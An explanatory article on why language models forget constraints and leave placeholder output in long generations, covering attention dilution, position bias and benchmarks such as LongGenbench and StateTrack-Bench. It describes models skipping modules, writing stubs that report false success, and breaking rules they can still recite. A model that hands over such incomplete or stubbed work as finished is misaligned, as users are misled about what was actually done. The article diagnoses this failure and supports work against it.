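# Forgotten constraints and placeholder output in long language-model generation

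## How a model writes a long text in one pass

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do the coding tools that now produce whole programs. In long outputs, a model may follow a requirement from the start of the prompt for ten pages and break it on the eleventh, leave out a section, or write a line such as "rest of the code unchanged" in place of the code. People often explain these faults by saying that "the context filled up", which is sometimes true. Following what the software does with one concrete job helps show when.

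### A program of forty modules

Suppose a user wants the software for a small mail-order shop. The specification runs to 800 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. It describes 40 modules in about a line each and sets six constraints, which must hold in every module:

- every function validates its input;
- money is a whole number of cents;
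- times are in UTC;
- errors go through one shared function, `report_error`;
- nothing outside the language's standard library;
- every module ends with a test.

The model has to write 40 modules of 400 tokens each, or 16,000 tokens in total. Checking all of it means testing six constraints in each module, which makes 240 checks.

A dropped constraint might look like this. Modules 1 to 26 store the price of a mug as `1250`, and module 27, which applies discounts, stores it as `12.50`. Module 27 runs. Its own test passes too, because the test uses the same wrong unit, and the fault surfaces only when the invoice module adds the two kinds of price together. A skipped module is simpler: the text goes from module 22 straight to module 24, or it closes after module 31 with a remark that the others follow the same pattern. Then there is the stub, a function that exists but does not do its job:

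```python
def issue_refund(order_id, cents):
    # TODO: add refund logic
    return True
```

The function has the right name and arguments, but it reports success for refunds that never happen. Counting the modules would reveal the gap at 23 but not the stub or the mispriced mug.

### Token by token

Before the model runs, software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This scheme goes back at least to *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, the network design from which today's language models descend. The original Transformer also produced its output one symbol at a time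 and took its earlier output as additional input at each step.

For the shop program, the model repeats this cycle 16,000 times. When it reaches the first token of module 40, its input is the specification followed by 15,600 tokens of its own code. In single-pass generation, the model writes the whole output in one continuous reply, so it cannot go back to correct module 27, and the faulty price format becomes part of the input for module 28. The six constraints are tokens near the start of this long sequence, and the model keeps no separate checklist of them. They can affect module 40 only through the same mechanism as every other token.

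That machinery is attention. At each position the network derives three vectors from the token there: a query, a key and a value. An attention head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $i$ up to $t$, by taking their dot product and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. This gives a score $s_{t,i}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

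$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{t,j})}$$

The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as a probability vector over the tokens that position $t$ can read from. Later positions get a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero. Because the total weight is fixed, every new token competes with the specification for weight, an effect called dilution.

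The decoder of the original Transformer had six layers with eight self-attention heads in each. Every head computes its own weights, so one can put nearly all its weight on the UTC rule while another puts almost none there.

*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a shift among open models towards hybrids, in which only some of the layers or heads attend to all earlier tokens (full attention). Gemma 4 mixes in sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. Qwen-3.5 and Kimi K3 mix in linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. In their small test models, of 376 million to 3 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues used a sliding window of 128 tokens in three of every four layers by default. They attribute the same window size to GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2.5. When such a model is partway through module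 40, only its full-attention layers can attend directly to the specification, or even to the start of module 40.

### The window, and the loop around it

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for a model released in September 2026.

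The specification and program together come to 16,800 tokens, or 1.6% of GPT-6 Astra's context window, and the program takes up an eighth of the model's output limit. If a late-2026 model writes the shop program in one pass and drops the rule about cents, a full context window is not the cause. Length may still be to blame. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, uses the term "context rot" for a decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows, which can begin well short of the limit.

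Most large model-written programs now come from agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools, rather than from a single pass. The surrounding software, or harness, sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin explains that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the text only grows, and a turn with hundreds of tool calls could exhaust the context window.

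Inside the loop, each reply is still a single pass as described above, but text from outside arrives between passes. A failed test can show that module 27 has the wrong unit. The model can also reopen the specification, which puts a fresh copy of the six constraints at the end of the context, next to the code it is about to write. The test run and the rereading happen only if the model requests them or someone has built them into the harness. In Codex, the loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, whether or not every module has been written.

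### Where a plan can sit

In a single pass, the specification is normally in the user's prompt and stays in the model's context until the last token. In a longer session, whether it stays there depends on where it first appeared and on the harness.

The system prompt, which the operator writes and which comes before the user's text, is the safest place for a specification. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves the system prompt unchanged even when the session outgrows the context window and the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary covers the user's requests and intent but does not keep the conversation verbatim, so a specification pasted into a message may survive only as a paraphrase. OpenAI's API documentation describes a different form of compaction, which returns every user message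 followed by one compacted item. An 800-token specification in a user message would survive there word for word.

A plan can also exist only in the model's reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. If the user's request is vague and the model works out the list of 40 modules while reasoning, it can still see the list while it writes that reply. Whether it can see the list in the next turn depends on the model. By default, OpenAI leaves reasoning from earlier turns out of the input for models older than GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 models keep it. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were the first in their families to keep it. Switching models can still remove the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot read the earlier model's reasoning. The interface drops that reasoning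 without an error, and Opus 5.5 answers without it. An automatic router can make such a switch, so the user may not know that it happened.

A file lies outside the window, so the model sees its contents only after something loads them. The file keeps the exact wording, but something has to load it again after compaction. Anthropic says Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the session's files, choosing the most recently changed. A specification that nobody has edited since the start would rank behind the latest modules and would probably be left out. Claude Code does reload project instructions from disk if they are in a file named CLAUDE.md at the root of the project.

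### Three causes that look alike

Suppose the shop program ends at module 38, and that module has no test. This could have at least three quite different causes, though to the user they all look as if the model lost track of what it was doing.

In a long session, the harness may have removed the oldest text, which tends to include the specification, to make room. OpenAI's API returns an error by default when the input is too long, but its optional "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation instead. Chat applications can also remove text on a "first in, first out" basis, as Anthropic notes of its own. A model without the specification cannot know that there should be 40 modules, or that each needs a test. This does not explain failures in a single pass that fits inside the context window, as the shop program does.

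**The reply hit its output limit.** Developers can set an output limit below the model's maximum, and reasoning counts towards it. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, a model that uses 4,900 on reasoning has 15,100 left for a 16,000-token program, so the text breaks off 300 tokens into module 38, just before the test. OpenAI says the reasoning for one reply can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 for reasoning and output when they start out. A reply can reach the limit before any visible text appears.

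The model did not apply the specification, even though all six constraints were in its context window. It ended its reply well before the length limit, leaving out two modules and one test.

Developers can tell these cases apart, up to a point. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field included in every successful reply. The value `max_tokens` means that the reply reached the limit set in the request, `model_context_window_exceeded` that it filled the window, and `end_turn` that the model finished on its own. OpenAI marks a truncated reply as "incomplete". Anyone who checks these markers can easily spot a cut-off, but a person typing into a chat window may never see them. However, `end_turn` doesn't show whether the work is complete. A program of 38 modules gets the same value as one of 40, and so does a program from a model that no longer had the specification. To find out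 whether the model still had the specification, the developer has to inspect the input it received.

If the specification was in that input, a tester can also ask the model what the constraints were. The model may recite all six even though it broke one. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction between recall and compliance, and measures each in a separate branch of the same dialogue.

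### Two claims to test

Much advice about long outputs rests on two claims. One is that failures grow with length. Anthropic's documentation states this as a fact about context, and the published experiment closest to the shop program gives it some support. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asked models for long sequential texts, such as a floor-by-floor design of a 100-floor skyscraper. The prompts included instructions for particular places, such as an aerial gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th. The benchmark scored separately how many of the floors (or diary entries, or city blocks) the model wrote and how many of the special instructions it carried out.

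Qwen2-72B completed 94.3% of the parts in tasks designed for about 16,000 tokens, but only 66.2% in tasks designed for 32,000. Its score for following special instructions was already low and fell much less, from 27.1% to 21.7%. GPT-4o completed 67.2% of the parts at the shorter length. It sometimes acknowledged that the task called for a long output and then gave only a few examples. Both models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, so a full window cannot explain the missing parts. The longer tasks also had more parts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the amount of work. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

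The other claim is that summarizing the history, or dividing the work among several agents, cures the problem. Anthropic calls compaction, which summarizes the history, the "primary strategy" for managing context in long-running conversations, and advises Claude Code users to send large reading jobs to a subagent, a helper with its own fresh context window. This advice makes sense for saving space, but the shop program already has enough space. If either remedy improves module 40, it must be for another reason, perhaps because the model applies the six constraints more reliably when less text surrounds them. Each remedy can also cause new errors, because the summary can leave out the rule about cents, and the agent that writes modules 21 to 40 may never receive it.

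## Why the prompt's influence weakens as the text grows

Most of the evidence for context rot comes from tests with long inputs and short answers. A tester gives a model a large body of text, asks one question, and varies either the amount of text or the position of the answer within it. The shop program instead has a short prompt and a long reply. The experiments are still relevant because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one. However, they apply only partly, since forty modules of related code differ from the essays and random strings that testers use as filler.

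### Finding one fact in a long input

In the best-known of these experiments, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer to a question, and varied that passage's position in the list. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lower in between. In the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20%, to below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. A version of the same model with a context window four times as large performed almost identically on inputs that fitted both.

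The shop specification sits at the start, one of the best positions on that curve, so a U-shaped model should recall the rule about cents better than what module 20 called its functions. But the curve is not universal. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs they often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the start, which would put the specification in the worst place.

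Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised the name and covered 18 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The testers hid a sentence (the "needle") in Paul Graham's essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answers. They kept the needle and the question fixed and varied the amount of text around them, testing eight lengths and eleven needle positions for each combination. Accuracy fell as the input grew. It fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the needle, and also when the text contained near misses, such as a writing tip from a college professor when the question asked about a classmate. The needle's position made no notable difference. Oddly, the models did better when the testers shuffled the sentences of the essays. Chroma does not explain this or the decline.

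Another of Chroma's tests is closer to long-form generation. The model had to copy a list that repeated one word and included a single different word, say "apples" among hundreds of "apple". The lists ran from 25 to 10,000 words. The task needs no search and almost no reasoning, yet every model copied less accurately as the list grew. Models placed the different word most accurately when it came early. On long lists they often kept repeating the common word until they hit the output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. Input and output grow together in this test, so their effects on accuracy can't be separated.

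Chroma sells search software that picks out a few relevant passages for a model to read. Its business benefits from the finding that long inputs hurt performance, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. But the company published its code, and university researchers have since reached a similar conclusion with a stricter method.

### Reciting the facts and still failing

A model might do badly on a long input because it cannot find the relevant passage, or because it finds the passage but uses it badly. To tell these apart, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt, filler in the middle and the question at the end. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and a simple exercise in adding three of fifty listed numbers. In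 a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and scored it zero if any token differed.

With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%. On the adding exercise, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8 points.

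Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space to remove possible distractions. Both of their small open models still lost at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens, often far more. When they put the facts directly before the question, with the blanks in front of both, the losses still reached 20 points. Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so that the network could attend only to the facts and the question. Llama's score on the adding exercise fell from 97% to 47%. Blocked filler takes no attention weight, so a model can get worse with length even without dilution. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. Du and colleagues attribute the loss to a bias over positions that models pick up in training.

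The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and about 3 on programs, while Gemini gained 6 on mathematics. Claude's results, including a loss of almost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, deserve little weight because the published table has identical rows for two of its four tasks, and the text and the table name different Claude models. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on any commercial model, since these sometimes refused to recite. The "perfect retrieval" in the title therefore refers only to two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

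One partial remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts, then give the same model a fresh prompt containing only those facts and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had much less to recover, gained at most 4 points on a standard long-input benchmark. Having an agent reread the specification before writing module 40 is a weaker remedy, because the earlier modules stay in its context.

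### Models of 2026

Newer models read far longer texts before their scores fall. One test, GraphWalks, gives the model a list of links between random codes and asks it to trace the links outward from a starting point. According to Agentpedia, a website that quotes Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on inputs of a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. The test mixes length with difficulty, though, because a longer input also contains a larger network of links to trace, as Chroma points out. On an easier version of the task, which asks only which codes point to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

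Difficulty caused most of the drop in scores in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens and others of up to 365,000. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks. Every model's scores fell sharply when the tasks were made harder along any of the benchmark's dimensions, including on the synthetic tasks, whose length stayed the same.

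The 16,800-token shop program is less than a seventh as long as the shortest of these inputs. None of these figures cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. They give no reason to think that 16,800 tokens alone would confuse a strong model of late 2026. They suggest that length hurts such a model, if at all, when the task is also hard, and obeying six constraints in forty modules is harder than finding one sentence.

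### The shrinking share

Dilution offers a reason why length might matter at any scale. Suppose an attention head gives every token the same score. The softmax then spreads the head's weight evenly, and after a prompt of $P$ tokens and $t$ new tokens the prompt as a whole receives

$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

For the shop program, $P$ is 800. The table shows the share at three points, along with the share of a single 20-token constraint.

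| New tokens | Modules written | Share of the specification | Share of one 20-token constraint | Score advantage needed to keep the specification at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 | 50% | 1.3% | 0 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 17% | 0.42% | 1.6 |
| 16,000 | 40 | 4.8% | 0.12% | 3.0 |

The last column shows how a network can counteract this weakening. If every token of the specification scores $b$ higher than every other token, the specification's share of attention becomes $Pe^b/(Pe^b+t)$, which stays at one half as long as $b = \ln(t/P)$. The required advantage grows slowly, from about 3 when the text is 20 times as long as the specification to about 6 when it is 400 times as long, at 320,000 tokens.

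If attention were spread evenly, rereading the specification would do little. A second copy at the end of the program would raise the specification's share of attention from 4.8% to 9.1%, counting both copies. If rereading helps a real model more than that, the extra gain must come from something the formula leaves out, such as how close the new copy is to the code the model is about to write.

### Influence through many layers

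Real networks have dozens of layers, so the specification can also influence later tokens indirectly. When the model processes a token in module 5, that token's vector comes to include some information from the specification. A token in module 40 that attends to module 5 picks up part of that information.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, counted such routes by treating attention as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every later token that can attend to it. The first token reaches every later token both directly and through the tokens in between. They proved that as layers are added, a growing share of the influence on every token traces back to the first one, whatever the text is about. Positional encodings, the signals that let the network judge how far apart two tokens are, counteract this by favouring nearby tokens within each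 layer.

Their model leaves out residual connections, which pass each token's own vector forward alongside whatever attention adds, so it predicts a bias towards early tokens but no U-shaped curve. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, restored these connections and obtained both ends of the U, because the last token's own vector then reaches the output almost intact. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also concludes that depth favours early tokens and strong residual connections favour recent ones. Chowdhury then measured how strongly a small change at each position affects the final vector in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The U was already present, with or without positional encodings. After training, the broad shape remained, with added spikes where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury does not claim that this measurement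 predicts how accurately a model retrieves a fact, so it is evidence only of an architectural bias towards the two ends.

Chowdhury's formula also shows how depth and dilution fit together. Without residual connections and with even attention, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (0 for the start of the text, 1 for the end) after $H$ layers has the density

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

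With one layer the density is flat, so the specification, which makes up 4.8% of the text, has 4.8% of the influence, as in the table. Adding up the density over the same stretch gives 19% for two layers and 41% for three. Depth slows the loss considerably but does not prevent it. With three layers and 160,000 new tokens instead of 16,000, the specification's share falls from 41% to 10%. Wu and colleagues find that early tokens gain influence as layers are added to a text of fixed length. This doesn't contradict dilution, in which the prompt loses influence as text is added while the network's depth stays fixed.

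### Why trained attention is uneven

All of these formulas assume equal scores, which is nearly right for a network with random weights but wrong for a trained one. Training works largely by making some scores higher than others, so that a head processing a price can give more weight to the line about cents. Trained heads also tend to put a lot of weight on the first token of the text, called an attention sink, even though that token carries no useful information. Positional encodings make the scores more unequal still.

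Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores a query assigns in Pythia-160m, an open model with 160 million parameters. The gap was about 2 before training. After training it was 17 to 18 in the early layers and larger in the deep ones. A gap of 17 makes the largest weight about 24 million times the smallest. Keeping half the weight on the shop specification through module 40 requires a score advantage of 3, which a trained head can easily produce. Whether trained heads do this is still an open question, and Xiang devised a way to measure it.

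### Two prompts and one continuation

Xiang's experiment uses two prompts that differ in some way, such as whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. The same human-written continuation follows both prompts, and the network processes each full text. After every layer, the network holds a vector for each token, called its hidden state, and it uses the final layer's hidden states to compute the probabilities of the next token. Because the continuations are identical, any difference between the two runs' hidden states at a given point in the continuation must come from the prompt. If the model had instead written its own continuation for each prompt, the texts would soon have diverged, and a difference in hidden states could have come from either the prompts or the continuations.

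Call the size of this gap after layer $l$, at the $t$-th token of the continuation, $\delta_l(t)$. Before the first layer it is zero, since the token is the same in both runs. In the first layer a difference can enter only through attention to the prompt itself. The scores cannot exceed a fixed limit, because the network rescales its vectors before computing them, so the prompt's share of the weight is at most some constant times $P/t$, and the gap obeys the same limit:

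$$\delta_1(t) \le c\,\frac{P}{t}.$$

In the second layer the earlier tokens of the continuation already carry gaps of their own, and attention averages over them. That average is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{j} \approx \frac{P\ln t}{t},$$

which is larger than $P/t$ by a factor of $\ln t$. Each further layer averages again and adds at most one more such factor. After $L$ layers,

$$\delta_L(t) = O\!\left(\frac{P(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}\right).$$

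A power of a logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the gap vanishes as $t$ grows. The proof also assumes that the vectors stay clear of zero before the network rescales them. Xiang checked this on the texts in the experiment but could not prove it in general. The phrase "no hair" in the title comes from physics, where it means that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

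In Xiang's terms, the prompt influences a new token by a direct path when that token attends to the prompt itself, and by a relay path when it attends to later tokens that already carry a trace of the prompt. The relay path produces the same logarithms that appear in Chowdhury's formula, and Xiang shows that they are unavoidable when attention is spread evenly.

The theorem describes what happens as the text grows without bound, but it gives no usable number for a real program because its constant depends on the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With a difference of 2, the formula caps the specification's share at the end of the shop program at 35%. With a difference of 17, the cap is above one million, which is meaningless because a share cannot exceed 1. The cap would fall below 1 only after about 19 billion tokens, thousands of times more than any current context window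 holds.

### How fast the trace fades

Only the measurements apply to texts of realistic length. Xiang used Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The main tests used 400 pairs of short prompts from public text collections: sentences with one word changed, paraphrases, English sentences and their French translations, and unrelated sentences. The continuations were Wikipedia passages. Xiang followed the gap for about 1,000 tokens in Pythia and 2,000 in Qwen, and fitted a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, to the part of the gap that different continuations shared.

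Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. When the text grows tenfold, 20% to 28% of the gap therefore remains, whereas plain dilution with no relay ($\alpha = 1$) would leave 10%. In untrained networks of the same design, the gap shrank more slowly, with $\alpha$ of about 0.2 to 0.5. The gap between two unrelated sentences started out larger than the gap between two sentences that differed in one word, but it shrank at nearly the same rate ($\alpha$ of 0.70 against 0.69 in the 11th layer of Pythia-160m).

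Splitting the gap into its paths shows why the prompt's influence fades faster after training. In the untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 73% to 97% of the late gap in every layer after the first, and barely faded. A simple model with even attention and one adjustable number per layer reproduced the curves of an untrained Pythia almost exactly, so dilution and relay are enough to explain its forgetting. Training weakened relay early, within about the first billion tokens and before attention sinks appeared. In the fully trained model, relay and direct contributions partly cancel each other, and their sum fades faster than either alone.

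This result may not carry over to a shop program that follows its specification, because the prompt stays useful throughout such a program. The continuations here were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, and a good predictor of Wikipedia text ought to ignore an irrelevant opening sentence. In a preliminary run, Xiang also tried continuations that the model had written from the prompt and found exponents within 0.1 of the others, which is somewhat reassuring. The deep layers of the trained models mostly kept the trace for longer on shuffled sentences than on coherent text. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives those layers something more relevant to attend to, but has not tested the idea. If it is right, well-organised code might weaken the specification's influence more than gibberish would.

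The models tested are another limit, since the largest has 1.5 billion parameters and the exponents come from models not trained to follow instructions. Xiang lists both size and instruction training as open questions. In the Qwen models, the prompt's influence faded more slowly towards the end of the measured range, so extending the curve to 16,000 tokens would be a guess. The proof also excludes sliding-window and linear attention, which many layers in today's hybrid models use.

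### Turning the prompt up

To test whether dilution causes the fading, which measurement alone cannot show, Xiang added a bonus of $s\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the score of each prompt token, where $q$ is the position of the current token and $s$ sets the strength. At $s = 1$ the bonus exactly cancels dilution under even attention. For the shop program, this bonus would be about 3 at the end of module 40, as in the table.

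In the trained Pythia-160m, the full bonus cut $\alpha$ in the 11th layer from 0.65 to 0.25. It also raised the model's perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. Half the bonus cut $\alpha$ to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6%. As a control, Xiang gave the same half-strength bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and $\alpha$ fell only to 0.63. At least in this model, then, the prompt's trace fades because the prompt loses attention, and no second mechanism seems necessary. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Du and colleagues, in which accuracy still fell when filler was blocked from taking attention. Both can be right, since Xiang measured a hidden trace of the prompt and Du and colleagues measured correct answers.

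Xiang also tested whether the bonus helps a model follow instructions. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 2,048 tokens with a system prompt telling it to answer only in French. The share of its outputs entirely in French rose from 31% without the bonus to 94% with half the bonus. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% without the bonus to between 94% and 100% with it.

The drawback was that the model kept mentioning its instruction. In the larger model, the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Part of this increase came from the test's fixed length, which forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In a more natural test of 32 eight-turn conversations, later replies didn't mention the instruction any more often, but the gain in French was also too small to distinguish from chance.

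A constant attention bonus worked as well as one that grows with the text, and it produced less echo in the single long replies. If dilution were the whole explanation, the growing bonus should have worked better, because it increases as the prompt's share of attention shrinks. A difference may be too small to see over 2,000 tokens. So far, the result supports only the claim that extra attention to an instruction helps a small model obey it.

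### What the written text carries

For long outputs, a corollary of the theorem matters more than the exponents. If two different prompts are followed by the same text, the probabilities of the next token can differ only by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as the gap, $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$. Late in a long text, the prompt would therefore act mostly through what the model has already written.

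For the shop program, this suggests that early behaviour would tend to persist, whether or not it follows the specification. If the first 26 modules store money in cents, the model has 26 examples of the rule when it writes module 27, and the specification's wording hardly matters. But if module 3 stores a price as `12.50`, that mistake becomes an example for module 4, and the instruction that might correct it grows weaker with each module.

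Some constraints would also last longer than others. The model sees the rule about cents applied in module after module, but nothing in modules 1 to 32 shows it what a one-time instruction for module 33 requires. The low scores for special instructions in LongGenbench fit this explanation, although a model could miss them for other reasons.

Xiang checked the idea on text that models wrote freely. A model produced 32 continuations for each of several prompts, and a simple classifier tried to tell from a short window of words which of two prompts had started each one. After 512 tokens, it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the same text followed both prompts, the hidden trace of the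 prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. Language most likely persists in free writing because a French prompt produces French words, which lead to more French. Still, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen texts in each scene switched language along the way. The test used only three scenes, all with small models.

This does not prove that early lapses persist when a model writes freely. The corollary compares two prompts at one step, with the history held fixed. Over many steps the differences it allows add up without limit, because the sum of $1/t$ diverges, so many small effects of the prompt could still shape a program in a way that the text alone would not. At the length of the shop program, the bound on each step is also far too loose to exclude anything. A large trained model may well have attention heads that attend to the line about cents every time it reaches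 a price.

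## Whether constraints are forgotten or remembered and ignored

Suppose module 27 of the shop program stores a price as `12.50`, breaking the rule to store prices in cents. Repeating the rule should help if the model can no longer state it, but may change little if the model can state it and broke it anyway. A tester could ask the model for the rule, but asking in the middle of the job spoils the experiment because the answer puts the rule at the end of the context, right before module 28.

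### One dialogue, two branches

StateTrack-Bench, the benchmark in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, avoids this problem by forking the dialogue. A chat history is text sent to the model, so a tester can copy it and continue each copy differently. In the compliance branch, the user asks the next ordinary question, and a judge checks whether the reply obeys the constraint. In the recall branch, the user asks the model to list every instruction currently in force. Neither branch contains the other's question or answer, so the recall test can't improve compliance.

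Each dialogue starts with one constraint, for instance that every answer must have exactly three bullet points. The user then asks several questions on the same subject without repeating the constraint. Some questions encourage breaking it, such as a request to explain the pros and cons of each approach. The five kinds of constraint were numbers, formats, personas, facts to remember, and conditional rules such as never recommending a product above $50. The testers checked each model at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, running 125 tests per model. A reply passes only if it follows the constraint and does what the user just asked.

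| Model | Replies that passed | At turn 3 | At turn 12 | Failures | Failures where the model could state the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
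| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |
| All seven | 91.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 79 | 70 |

The average barely changed between turn 3 and turn 12. For each of the 79 failed replies, the testers used a copy of the dialogue to ask the model to list its instructions. It stated the constraint correctly in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more than half of the failures, but the share is similar without it (27 of 32). These results suggest that a model can usually still state a constraint it has broken.

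### What a correct recital proves

Correctly reciting a broken rule is weaker evidence than it seems that the model remembered the rule and ignored it. The whole dialogue fits in the context window, so the rule is still there word for word, and the recall question prompts the model to look for it. A correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the rule when asked, but not whether the rule had any influence while the model was writing about something else. Du and colleagues found the same gap between retrieval and use with facts instead of rules.

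A model's failure to state a constraint is also ambiguous, because it doesn't prove that the model forgot it. In a smaller check with ten tests per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the constraint six times but stated it only once. In one published example, it refused to list its instructions, which is different from forgetting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not state the constraint in any of its ten tests, although in the main experiment it had stated it after 43 of its 47 failures to follow it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* does not explain the discrepancy.

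The figure of 88.6% may also be too high. A reply that obeys the constraint but fails to complete the user's request counts as a failure, and if the model then recites the constraint, the case is classed as remembered and ignored. In the smaller check, DeepSeek-v4-Flash obeyed the constraint every time but passed only half the tests, because it did not complete the requests. It is unclear how many of the 70 cases are like this.

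GPT-5.4 judged the replies and was also one of the seven models tested. Human evaluators agreed with its verdicts on 93.3% of a sample of 120, so this is probably a small problem. The scores by type of constraint are a bigger problem. GPT-5.4-mini's five scores by type average 89%, but its overall score is 98.4%, and these cannot both be right. The conclusion that models keep facts and personas better than formats and numbers depends on the scores by type.

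*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) reports another forked test, on longer pieces of work. Each of 38 briefs was for a research proposal and included five to eight hard constraints and some banned approaches. Over six turns, the user pressed for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof forked the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief. Every final restatement that the output limit did not cut short was accurate enough to pass.

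Kruthof counted the runs in which a model restated the brief correctly but broke or stretched a hard constraint in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate ran from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ran from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rate varies too much between judges to establish how often models break rules they can recite. The results do show that it happens, since both judges scored adherence lower after the user's pressure than in a single reply. Human raters also found more outright violations under pressure, in 36.6% of proposals compared with 7.7% of those written in a single reply.

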